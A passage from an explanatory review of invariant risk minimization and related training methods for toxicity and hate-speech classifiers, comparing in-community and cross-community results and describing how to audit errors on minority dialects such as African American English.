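IRM can detect that x₃ is unreliable only if the relation between x₃ and y already varies in the training data. In the version by Arjovsky and colleagues, x₁ and the noise in y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best weight on x₃ is 10/11 in the first and 20/21 in the second, whereas a model that uses x₁ alone needs a weight of 1 in both. The weights on x₃ differ by only about 0.04, but that is enough for IRM to remove x₃. The penalty condition has the form σ²·(an expression in the weights) + a₃² = 0, where σ² is the variance that changes between environments, and it can hold for both values of σ² only if a₃ = 0. If the variances were the same in both environments,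 IRM would keep x₃, no matter how unreliable it later became.

In the same paper, Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. ERM got 87.4% of the training images right but only 17.1% of the test images. IRM got 70.8% of the training images and 66.9% of the test images right. The best possible model that ignores colour would get 75%. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the choice of settings for IRM took account of results in the test environment, which gave it a considerable advantage.

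The penalty treats user reports and local expressions alike, since the relationship of each to the label varies from place to place. Researchers often call such features "spurious", and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* does so. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word because the correlation is genuine when the label causes the feature. The word fits x₂, the local expression, even less well, since the expression does make a comment more toxic on Forum A.

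### An expression that is uninformative elsewhere

Complete reversals may be rare. Most of the Reddit phrases shown earlier predicted removal in some subreddits and were uninformative in others. In the example, this pattern corresponds to c = +1 on Forum A and c = 0 on Forum B, where people use x₂ just as much but it is unrelated to toxicity.

Forum B's condition becomes a₁² + a₂² − a₁ = 0. As before, subtracting Forum A's condition leaves a₂ = 0, so IRM removes the expression. IRM's error is then 2 on Forum A and 1 on Forum B, an average of 1.75 if three quarters of the comments come from Forum A. ERM gives x₂ a weight of 0.75 and has errors of 1.06 and 1.56, an average of 1.19. Removing the expression raises the average error more here than in the reversal case, because ERM's weight on x₂ does less harm on Forum B.

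Choraria and colleagues simulated this case with 20 features and four environments. Ten features affected the label in all four environments, and the other ten in only two. IRM suppressed the features whose effect varied, as expected from the algebra.

The same numbers have a different meaning if the labels are biased. Suppose that x₂ measures harmless dialect, which Forum A's annotators mark as toxic and Forum B's do not. The recorded labels follow the same equations as before, with c equal to 1 and 0, so the measured errors are still 1.75 for IRM and 1.19 for ERM. But true toxicity is now x₁ plus noise on both forums. Measured against that, IRM's error is 1 on both forums and ERM's is 1.56. IRM has therefore removed a bias, and its measured error is higher than ERM's only because the labels are biased.

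### An expression that never occurs elsewhere

Now suppose that nobody on Forum B uses the expression, so x₂ is always 0 there. Forum B's condition no longer involves a₂ and reduces to a₁² − a₁ = 0, which allows a₁ = 1. Forum A's condition then becomes a₂² = a₂, which allows a₂ = 1. The model with both coefficients equal to 1 has an error of 1 on both forums, as good as a model that also receives each comment's forum as input. IRM selects it because it satisfies the condition and has the lowest risk.

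IRM can keep gamers' slang such as "gank" if the other communities never use it, because the word's weight does not affect predictions in those communities.

Few words are completely absent from a large forum. Suppose x₂ does occur on Forum B but is uninformative there, and is so much rarer that it has only a tenth of the variance it has on Forum A. A model with weights of about 0.86 on x₁ and 1.11 on x₂ then passes the test. Its errors are 1.03 on Forum A and 1.14 on Forum B, compared with 2 and 1 for the model without x₂. Models that use x₂ can pass until its variance on Forum B reaches about 17% of its variance on Forum A. Above that, the penalty removes x₂. Whether a model keeps a local word can therefore depend on how often outsiders use it.

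In 2021, Choraria and colleagues conjectured that invariant risk minimization (IRM) would discard features found in only one community. The IRM condition does not require this when a feature is truly absent from the other communities. Their argument is stronger for words that several communities use with different meanings or consequences.

### Methods that make communities look alike

The conjecture also fits distribution matching better than it fits IRM. IRM restricts how features relate to the label. Distribution matching instead requires the features themselves to have the same distribution in every environment, regardless of the label. Adversarial domain adaptation, a common version, trains a second network to guess which environment each text came from and adjusts Φ until the guesses fail.

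If Forum B never uses x₂, the score a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ has a variance of a₁² + a₂² on Forum A and a₁² on Forum B. The two variances are equal only if a₂ = 0. Matching therefore removes an expression that IRM could keep, and it does so because the expression reveals the community.

If the expression is equally common on both forums but has opposite meanings, its distribution is already the same, so matching has nothing to correct. The model keeps ERM's compromise weight of 0.5 on x₂, and the error on Forum B remains 3.25.

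| Use of x₂ on Forum B | IRM condition | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|
| As common as on Forum A, opposite meaning | Removes it | Lets it stay |
| As common as on Forum A, uninformative | Removes it | Lets it stay |
| Never occurs | Lets it stay | Removes it |

A developer who wants to protect rare local vocabulary should therefore be more wary of distribution matching than of IRM. Matching also causes trouble when communities differ in how much abuse they contain. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two environments in which 50% and 90% of the labels are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both, the model must flag the same share of texts in both. A model that is perfect in one environment flags half the texts in the other and so gets at least 40% of them wrong. (Their paper puts the highest possible accuracy at 20%, but the arithmetic gives 60%.)

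A refinement avoids that problem by matching the features separately for each label. But Arjovsky and colleagues also show that it can fail when the mix of texts differs between environments. In their example, the full input relates to the label in the same way in every environment, yet the refined method almost always rejects it.

### Lemma 1 and sufficiency

Choraria and colleagues (2023) generalise the two-forum example to any number of features. The features are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1 in every environment. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The weight of x₁, w₁, is the same in every environment, and the other weights vary.

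Their Lemma 1 rests on one assumption: in at least one training environment, all the varying weights are zero, so that only x₁ matters there. Under this assumption, the best model with zero penalty uses x₁ alone, with weight w₁. (The paper calls it the only such model, but a model that always outputs 0 passes too.)

Subtracting the special environment's penalty condition from any other environment's condition shows that the products of the model's weights and that other environment's true weights must add up to zero over the varying features. These features therefore cannot lower the error in any environment. Each one only adds its squared weight to the error, so the error is lowest when the model gives them all zero weight.

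The lemma covers an expression that is informative on Forum A and uninformative on Forum B. It does not cover an absent expression, which has no variance. Its assumption also fails when c is +1 on one forum and −1 on the other, because x₂ matters on both, but the direct calculation gives the same result. Any two different values of c will remove a single varying feature that has equal variance on both forums.

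The usual argument for IRM makes the much stronger assumption of sufficiency, which requires y to be independent of x given Φ(x) in every environment. This means that once Φ(x) is known, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. In the two-forum example, adding x₂ to a model that already uses x₁ and c reduces its error from 2 to 1, so the invariant feature is not sufficient on either forum.

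Sufficiency can hold even when a word has two meanings, because the text may reveal which one applies. "Attack" next to "bishop" is probably about chess. A representation that combines the two words can have the same relation to abuse everywhere, even though "attack" alone does not. Sufficiency fails when the meaning depends on a fact outside the text, such as who used a reclaimed slur.

(The 2021 paper also uses the term "group sufficiency", which is a fairness measure. It requires that texts with the same score have the same average label in every group. The IRM model in the two-forum example meets this requirement, although its errors are twice as large as they need to be.)

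This is consistent with the theory of Arjovsky and colleagues, which excludes such cases. The theory allows environments to differ in many ways, but the average label, given the features that determine it, must be the same in all of them. This condition fails when c changes sign.

Who labels the data affects whether the exclusion matters. The paper by Arjovsky and colleagues ends with a dialogue in which one character argues that the relation between input and label is often stable when people produce the labels from the input, provided that the labeling process is consistent and shared across environments. Crowdworkers who see only the text, not the forum, fit this description. On average they give identical comments identical labels, so a reversal that depends on the forum cannot show up in their data. Labels from each forum's own moderators can contain such a reversal, which gives invariance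 training something to remove.

### When the training keeps what it should remove

So far, the penalty has removed x₂ whenever its relation to the label clearly differed between the forums, but this is not guaranteed with more features. Suppose a model uses x₁, x₂ and x₃ together, with c at +1 and −1 and all variances equal to 1. If it gives each feature a weight of ½, its penalty is zero on both forums. It is the best possible model for Forum A, where its error is 0.5, but its error on Forum B is 1.5 because it scores a friendly expression as hostile.

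This happens because x₃ contains y, and y on Forum B contains −x₂. The two contributions of x₂ therefore cancel there, leaving a score that is less informative but correctly scaled. The penalty checks only the scaling, so this model passes. Another model that passes has weights of ⅓, 0 and ⅔ and an error of 0.67 on both forums. But if Forum A makes up more than five sixths of the average, the first model, which misreads Forum B, has the lower average error.

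More varied training data solves the problem here, and it takes three forums to remove both features. Training on two forums that agree on the meaning of x₂ but have different variances removes x₃. Adding a third forum, where x₂ has the opposite meaning, then removes x₂ as well.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a similar rule for classification. In their model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and others have averages that shift between environments. If Φ and the mixing of the features are both linear, IRM's best solution is the invariant model only when there are more environments than dimensions of shifting features. Otherwise, it relies on the shifting features. In some cases, a model that uses only the shifting features satisfies IRM's condition and has lower training error than the invariant model. A very large number of words could shift in use between communities,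 and even the Reddit study had only 97 communities.

Another weakness of IRMv1 is that it checks only one slope per environment, which is a weaker test than the full IRM condition. Kamath and colleagues show this with an example that has a label of +1 or −1 and two clues. The stable clue is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The shifting clue is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the size of the score when the clues agree and when they conflict. The score's sign always follows the stable clue. Loss is half the average squared error.

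| Model | Score if clues agree | Score if clues conflict | Loss in the first training environment | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on the shifting clue even more than ERM does. In the first training environment, the average label is about 0.95 when the clues agree and 0.38 when they conflict. The IRMv1 scores are slightly too high when the clues agree, which is the more common case, and clearly too low when they conflict. These two errors cancel in the slope. The full condition applies to each average separately, and the averages differ between environments.

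Adding training environments does not help if the shifting clue is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them. Increasing the penalty weight λ makes the model rely more on the shifting clue. This damages the model's confidence but not its accuracy, which is identical across all three models because they put every case in the same class. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with the same error rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM.

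Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, likewise note that the original penalty can be arbitrarily small even when the representation is not invariant.

For non-linear models such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that behaves like the invariant one on nearly all the training data and like ERM everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because it departs from the invariant model only on rare training examples. On a sufficiently different community, it makes the same mistakes as ERM, and if the shifting features reverse strongly enough there, it gets almost everything wrong. The proof shows that such models exist and score well on the training objective, but not that ordinary training finds them.

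Most of these results assume unlimited data. With real samples, every feature's relation to the label differs slightly between environments by chance, and a strict penalty may reject all of them. Kamath and colleagues started with three environments in which the strict condition selects the invariant model, then changed the clues' error rates by at most 0.005. Sampling error in several thousand comments can easily be that large. After the change, the strict condition allowed only the model that always outputs 0. IRMv1 gave sensible results for small λ but collapsed abruptly to 0 as λ grew. The researchers know of no principled way to choose λ.

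A developer therefore cannot tell from the training method which local expressions a classifier still uses. A safer approach is to add or replace an expression in otherwise identical comments and measure how much the finished model's scores change.

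## Measuring what toxicity classifiers gain and lose

Going by the two-forum example, invariance training should make a classifier worse on some communities and better on others. Only experiments can show how large the two effects are on real text. A useful experiment scores each model on new comments from the communities in its training data (in-distribution performance) and on comments from communities absent from that data (out-of-distribution performance).

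Testing a classifier on only one collection of posts can mislead. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on one English collection of offensive posts, where it reached a macro F1 of 0.80. On a second English collection it scored 0.43. Further training on 500 posts from the second collection raised the score there to 0.51, but macro F1 on the first collection fell to an average of 0.44, with three runs ranging from 0.25 to 0.69. Training on both collections together also gave 0.51 on the second, while the score on the first was 0.76.

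Judging a classifier only by its accuracy in its training environments is just as risky. In the first experiment applying invariant risk minimization (IRM) to toxicity, an ordinary classifier was 85% accurate in those environments but classified fewer than half the comments correctly in a new one.

### IRM on news comments

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) applied this family of methods to fairness in toxicity classification, to their knowledge for the first time. They used Civil Comments, a collection of about 2 million comments from news sites. For about 450,000 of these, annotators had recorded which demographic groups the comment was about. Around 28% of the comments about Black people were labeled toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so an ordinary classifier can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity.

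Arjovsky and colleagues had suggested treating each demographic group as an environment. Adragna and colleagues instead put comments about a group and other comments into every environment, and varied how strongly the mention went with toxicity:

| Environment | Toxic comments that mention the group | Harmless comments that mention the group |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 80% | 20% |
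| Second training environment | 90% | 10% |
| Test environment | 10% | 90% |

Half the comments in each environment were toxic. A classifier that checked only for the mention would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

A pretrained language model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and two simple classifiers (logistic regressions) learned from those numbers. The classifiers differed in design only in the IRM penalty, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The researchers repeated it for four identities. All figures are percentages, and the equalised-odds gap is the average of the differences in false positive rate and miss rate.

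| Identity mentioned | Training accuracy, ERM | Training accuracy, IRM | Test accuracy, ERM | Test accuracy, IRM | Test equalised-odds gap, ERM | Test equalised-odds gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 |

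(The training accuracies come from comments held back from the training environments.)

For comments about Black people, IRM lowered accuracy by about 5 points on data similar to its training data but raised it by about 10 points in the test environment, and the equalised-odds gap shrank by 20 points. For neurodiversity, a category that covers mental illness and learning disabilities, IRM lowered accuracy by nearly 3 points on data similar to its training data and did not raise it in the test environment.

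Despite these gains, IRM's best test accuracy was only 62.5%. Guessing would get 50%, since half the test comments were toxic. To estimate what a fully invariant model could achieve, Adragna and colleagues trained a model on comments that mentioned no identity, and it reached 80.3%. IRM came close to that figure in the training environments but fell about 20 points short in the test environment. A model that had stopped using identity mentions should have done about equally well in training and testing.

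A follow-up experiment supports this reading. The researchers added a flag to each comment showing whether it mentioned the group. ERM's test accuracy dropped by 8 to 16 points and IRM's by 2 to 6, so IRM still relied on the mention, but less than ERM did. With the flag, IRM also beat ERM for neurodiversity, by 57% to 47%. The two may have tied originally because the classifiers could not easily tell from the text which comments concerned neurodiversity, so ERM relied less on the mention there.

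The settings for both methods came from a search over 50 candidates, judged partly by their accuracy in the test environment. A developer preparing for an unknown community could not measure that accuracy.

### Was the invariant feature just length?

Adragna and colleagues suspected that IRM was relying on comment length, so they compared two ways of combining the numbers that represent each word. Adding the numbers tends to give longer comments larger totals, while averaging them removes the information about length but keeps their proportions. These runs included the identity flag.

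| Word numbers | Training accuracy, ERM | Training accuracy, IRM | Test accuracy, ERM | Test accuracy, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added up | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Averaged | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

Without length, IRM did no better than guessing, and ERM did almost exactly as badly as a model that looks only for the mention. The researchers concluded that length was the best candidate for the invariant feature.

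That may be right, but an average of the numbers representing each word should still reflect insults, so it is odd that IRM learned nothing useful from the text. Averaging also makes the numbers smaller, and the training discouraged large weights, which could have made the text hard to use alongside a flag that is always 0 or 1. As the two-forum example showed, a model that gives every comment the same score automatically meets IRM's condition. The 50% could therefore mean that the penalty was too strong for these inputs.

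If IRM was indeed relying on length, it was using a feature that was stable across environments drawn from a single collection of news comments. Adragna and colleagues warn that it would probably work less well on Twitter, which limits the length of posts. Unless environments differ in many ways, the features they share are unlikely to have much to do with abuse.

The experiment is also not a close test of the 2021 conjecture, because the feature that varied was the mention of an identity, not dialect. People write about Black Americans in every variety of English, and a comment in AAE need not mention race. Mentioning a group is not abusive in itself, so most of the accuracy IRM lost on data like its training data was probably accuracy that ERM had gained by wrongly using identity mentions to predict toxicity. The researchers created the reversal by selecting comments. Real forums differ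 in how often talk about a group is hostile, but a swing from 90% to 10% would be extraordinary.

### CATCH: separating hate from its target

Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) worked with real platforms in *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection*. They based their system, CATCH, on the observation that platforms differ in whom their users attack. Earlier research had found more gender-based hate on YouTube and Reddit, and more race-based hate on Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network.

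They drew this as a causal graph in which the platform influences the target of a post, and the target and a second component together produce the text. Only the second component determines whether the post is hateful, and they assume that it works the same way on every platform.

CATCH tries to recover the two components from the text:

1. A pretrained language model, RoBERTa, turns the post into a list of numbers.
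2. One network extracts a hate component from those numbers. Another assigns the post to a type of target, such as race, religion, gender or disability.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the post from the two components, which forces them to retain its content between them.
4. A classifier predicts whether the post is hateful from the hate component alone.

Unlike IRM, CATCH trains on one platform at a time, so it cannot learn which features vary between platforms. The researchers instead decided in advance that the target is the part that varies. A forum's private slang for an insult could therefore stay in the hate component, while a useful clue about which groups the forum tends to attack should be removed. The training objective only encourages this separation, because it does not directly penalise information about the target that ends up in the hate component.

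Sheth and colleagues trained on each of four platforms in turn and tested on all four. The strongest home scores came from HateBERT, a version of BERT with further training on about 1.5 million messages from banned Reddit communities. The table gives macro F1, with the three unfamiliar platforms averaged:

| Training platform | Home, HateBERT | Home, CATCH | Elsewhere, HateBERT | Elsewhere, CATCH |
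|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Reddit | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Twitter | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| YouTube | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

On average, CATCH scored 8 points lower than HateBERT when tested on the platform it was trained on and 5.5 points higher when tested on a different one. It beat HateBERT on 11 of the 12 cross-platform pairings; the exception was training on YouTube and testing on Gab. Both models still did much worse on platforms they weren't trained on.

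### When would the trade pay?

Suppose that a share u of the posts comes from platforms with no training data. A model's average score is then (1 − u) times its home score plus u times its score elsewhere. CATCH and HateBERT tie when the loss at home equals the gain elsewhere:

0.080 × (1 − u) = 0.055 × u, so u = 0.080 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 59%.

On these figures, CATCH is the better choice only if more than about 59% of the traffic comes from unseen platforms. The break-even depends on the training platform, from 54% for Gab to 71% for YouTube. (Macro F1 does not average exactly over mixed traffic, so the formula is an approximation.)

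The calculation also assumes that one model must handle every post. An operator usually knows which platform a post comes from, and could run HateBERT on the familiar platforms and CATCH on the rest. On these averages, this split would do at least as well as using either model throughout, whatever the value of u.

### Why 59% is a rough figure

The 59% break-even does not measure the effect of invariance alone, because the two models differ in many other ways. CATCH is built on RoBERTa and has a decoder attached, while HateBERT is built on the older BERT. HateBERT had also been trained on a large amount of Reddit text before the experiment, so Reddit was not really an unseen platform for it. With HateXplain, another of the paper's baselines, the break-even drops to about 50%, but HateXplain had already been trained on posts from Twitter and Gab.

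A cleaner comparison would keep the architecture and remove only the separation of hate and target. Sheth and colleagues tested versions of CATCH with parts missing, and these did 10 to 18% worse. But they tested them only on platforms other than the one used for training, so it is unknown how much the separation reduces performance on the training platform.

The definition of hateful also differs across the four data sets. For Reddit, the researchers set a cutoff of 0.5 on a continuous severity score. For Gab and Twitter, crowdworkers had labelled each post and explained their choice. The share of hateful posts ranged from 27% on Twitter to 76% on Gab.

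Such differences in labelling can lower scores considerably. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.80 to 0.43 mainly to annotation standards, since both collections were in English. The second collection came from a search for identity terms and contained much indirect discrimination without swearing. But only 12% of its test posts were inoffensive, compared with about two thirds of the first collection, and this difference could explain part of the drop. Scores also varied by test set in *PersonaHate* (2026), which trains detectors on synthetic posts. The same detector scored an F1 of 71% on one benchmark and 90% on another with a different labelling scheme.

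Some of the individual scores are uncertain too. The YouTube data set has only 1,026 comments. In a later paper by some of the same researchers, HateBERT scores 0.52 instead of 0.62 when trained on YouTube and tested on Gab, although the two data sets are the same sizes. Using the lower score would lower the break-even from 59% to 56%.

### PEACE and HATE-WATCH

That later paper, *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024), presents HATE-WATCH, a version of CATCH for platforms where nobody has labelled the targets. HATE-WATCH predicts the target of each post, keeps the high-confidence predictions, and makes the representations of posts that seem to share a target more similar.

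*PEACE* (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system from the group, adds information instead of separating out a platform-specific part. It takes two existing models, one for sentiment and one for aggression, and uses the words they focus on to guide a hate-speech classifier. The idea is that hostility sounds negative and aggressive on any platform.

The same calculation works for all three systems, with HateBERT as the baseline each time. PEACE appears three times because the later papers retested it on their own data.

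| System | Where the results come from | Loss at home, points of macro F1 | Gain elsewhere, points | Break-even share of unseen traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATCH | CATCH paper | 8.0 | 5.5 | 59% |
| HATE-WATCH | HATE-WATCH paper | 4.8 | 5.6 | 46% |
| PEACE | PEACE paper | 1.4 | 5.9 | 19% |
| PEACE | HATE-WATCH paper | 2.8 | 2.8 | 50% |
| PEACE | CATCH paper | 10.5 | 1.3 | 89% |

The break-even for PEACE ranges from 19% to 89% depending on the data sets, a wider spread than the differences between the systems. The results in PEACE's own paper suggest that adding stable cues loses much less than removing unstable ones, but the other two rows undermine that conclusion. None of these percentages can be assumed to hold on a new platform, though developers can easily repeat the calculation on local data.

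*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group, describes CADET, a system designed to ignore whether hate is explicit or implied. When trained on explicit hate and tested on implied hate, CADET averaged an F1 of 0.82 over four data sets, compared with 0.70 for HATE-WATCH. The paper gives no scores for the style each model was trained on, so readers cannot work out how much performance is lost by ignoring style.

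### Robust training on Civil Comments

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) also uses Civil Comments, with a more modern classifier and 200,000 comments. It compares ERM with two methods that give more weight to groups on which a model does badly, but does not test IRM. A group is a combination of the identity mentioned and the label, such as harmless comments about Muslims. Reweighting counts comments from rare groups more heavily. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) keeps increasing the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

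The results for comments that mention white people illustrate the trade:

| Measure | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC over all comments | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Chance that a toxic comment with no identity outscores a harmless one about white people | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Chance that a toxic comment about white people outscores a harmless one with no identity | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
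| Harmless comments about white people with a score above 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

Both methods made the classifier less likely to flag harmless comments about white people, which also made toxic comments about them harder to detect. This loss occurs within the community the classifier was trained on, and it barely shows in the overall AUC, which fell by little more than a point.

The last row matters for platforms that automatically delete comments with very high scores. ERM scored none of the harmless comments about white people above 0.99, whereas the other two methods scored between 3 and 4% of them above that level. One harmless comment, which compared somebody's white skin to the Clintons', scored 0.91 under ERM and 0.99 under both alternatives.

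Group DRO also interfered with human review. Under ERM, if moderators took over the 30% of comments on which the classifier was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Under Group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments went up, because high confidence was no longer a reliable sign that the classifier was correct.

Surana tested only the ERM model on an unfamiliar data set, so the test doesn't settle whether robust training helps on such data. The model's AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, barely better than guessing. The new data set, HateXplain (the source of the classifier of that name), consists of social media posts. Surana counted only hate speech as toxic there and treated merely offensive posts as non-toxic, although similar rudeness could count as toxic in Civil Comments. Part of the drop must come from that change of definition.

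### Tests on real communities

Subreddits are natural settings for testing classifiers across communities, with moderators' removals as labels. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained a separate language model for each of 15 subreddits, using equal numbers of removed and kept comments. Models of the best type were about 78% accurate on the subreddits they were trained on. On three subreddits that the researchers examined closely, models trained on other communities averaged between 58% and 69% accuracy.

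Some models transferred better than the averages suggest. On r/movies, models trained on r/aww, a forum for cute pictures, and on r/nba reached 80%. In r/AskReddit, whose own models did poorly, models from 7 to 10 of the other communities beat the local one. It was hard to predict which models would transfer well. Zhan and colleagues checked whether models were more accurate when transferred between subreddits with similar descriptions or similar rules. For each kind of similarity, they found a significant link in 2 of 45 tests, about as many as chance would produce.

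Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, come closest to a natural test of shared versus local signals. Using comments from seven subreddits, they built one set of models that specialised by community and another that specialised by type of violation, such as incivility or spam. The second set grouped comments from different communities that broke the same kind of rule. For each new comment, the system combined the predictions of the most relevant models.

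The community models did better on unseen subreddits than the models built around shared norms, though shared norms might be expected to transfer more easily. Across 30 such subreddits, the community models reached an F1 of 0.72 in their best configuration, compared with 0.67 for the shared-norm models and 0.66 for a single model trained on all seven communities. The shared-norm models were also slightly worse on the communities they were trained on, where the versions built on the language model Mistral scored 0.72, against 0.74 for the community models.

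The shared-norm models performed more consistently across communities. In one set of runs, they stayed between 0.58 and 0.69, while the community models ranged from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a video game forum. An operator most concerned about the worst-served community might reasonably prefer the shared-norm models, for the same reason that one might choose invariance training.

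But both sets of models could still use every word in a comment. They differed in how the researchers had grouped the training data. The labels also cover much besides toxicity, and Detoxify, a general toxicity classifier, scored only 0.38 on the same unseen subreddits.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to isolate what happens to toxicity detection when training removes community-specific features. Adragna and colleagues isolated the penalty but used an artificial shift in identity mentions. The CATCH, HATE-WATCH and PEACE papers used real platforms but changed the architecture, pretraining and label definitions at the same time. The Reddit studies used natural communities but did not remove community-specific features.

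The experiment would not be especially difficult. It needs several real communities, some held back for testing, and two copies of one model that differ only in the invariance penalty. A developer would first list the local expressions in the training communities, then check whether the penalty had reduced how much the model relied on them. Without this check, the developer could not tell whether a drop in accuracy came from losing those expressions or from something else, such as the penalty collapsing the model.

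Labelling is harder, because the labels need to follow one definition of abuse without erasing local meanings. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) offers a partial template. For its test set, annotators independently labelled comments from several Chinese platforms using the same procedure, and a third party settled disagreements. The paper also measures how far apart the platforms are, partly by vocabulary overlap, and the platform missing from the training data was the most distant.

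To judge local meaning, the annotators would also have to know each community and its dialect, and see where each comment was posted. Otherwise, their labels could hide a real loss or make the removal of a bias look like a loss.

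## Auditing errors on minority dialects

An audit measures a classifier's errors separately for each dialect. After invariance training, a developer needs one to find out whether the model lost a useful signal or a bias, because a drop in the pooled score looks the same in both cases. An audit has four steps:

1. Collect posts in the dialect, along with comparable posts in the mainstream variety.
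2. Have people who know the dialect label them.
3. Compare false positives and false negatives between the two sets.
4. Test whether vocabulary, grammar or topic causes the difference.

Researchers skip the second step more often than any other. Most of the results below rely on labels from people who may not know the dialect, or on no labels.

### Finding text in a dialect

Social media posts aren't labeled with the author's dialect, so most audits of AAE rely on a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) describe in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with 59.2 million public tweets from 2013 that included the sender's coordinates. For each tweet, they looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group it was sent from, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then averaged these percentages over each author's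 tweets.

The model has one list of word frequencies for each of the four categories, and assumes that every word in a tweet comes from one of the lists. The program assigns each word to a list, recalculates the frequencies from the assignments, and repeats this 300 times. The chance that a word goes to list k is proportional to

(frequency of the word in list k) × (nₖ + 10πₖ) ÷ (n + 10),

leaving out a small smoothing term. Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, nₖ is how many of them are currently on list k, and πₖ is category k's share of the population where the author tweets. The neighbourhood therefore counts as much as ten words of text. The researchers chose the number 10 themselves and call the choice inherently difficult. A tweet's AAE score is the share of its words that end up on the list associated with Black neighbourhoods.

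Blodgett and colleagues checked the model's results against what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common on the AAE-associated list as on the others, and "sholl" (sure) was about 1,800 times as common. Habitual "be" occurred 12 times as often in tweets by users with high AAE scores as in tweets by users with high scores for the white-associated list. So the model picks up the dialect, at least for large groups of users.

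The formula is less reliable for single tweets. If all the words in a tweet are equally common on all four lists, the text contains no evidence of dialect, so the formula relies on the neighbourhood's racial makeup. In an area that is 90% Black, such a tweet has an expected score of 90%. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) acknowledge in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* that a high score can come from the neighbourhood alone.

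Researchers also dispute what the score means. Many Black Americans write in AAE only sometimes or never, and some people who write in it are not Black. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*) found a correlation of only 0.21 between the scores and the race that Twitter users reported in a survey. Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022, *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*) add that non-Black users who imitate AAE often get it wrong, and their tweets may be in the collection too. An audit that uses these scores therefore measures errors on tweets with AAE-like wording, which is not enough on its own to support conclusions about Black users.

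### Getting labels from people who know the dialect

Labels depend on what annotators know about the author. Sap and colleagues showed this with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of paid crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. Each tweet received five ratings per group.

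Workers who saw only the text of AAE tweets said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% for workers who also saw the tweet's dialect and 30.1% for those who also saw the author's likely race. When asked whether the tweet offended them personally, the three groups said yes in 26.9%, 23.2% and 18.0% of ratings, and the difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

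Some of this may have happened because workers simply followed a hint in the instructions. Both informed groups had read that certain words, including a form of the n-word, are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the researchers had no ratings from AAE speakers to use as a standard. The experiment therefore shows that the labels are unstable, but not which ones are right.

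For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) got labels from the community concerned. From tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, they picked 109 that used slurs in ways that seemed harmless. They replaced each slur with a blank, then filled the blanks with eight different LGBTQ+ slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators, two per post, judged whether the resulting posts would be harmful if written by a member of the group the slur refers to, and whether they would be harmful if written by an outsider.

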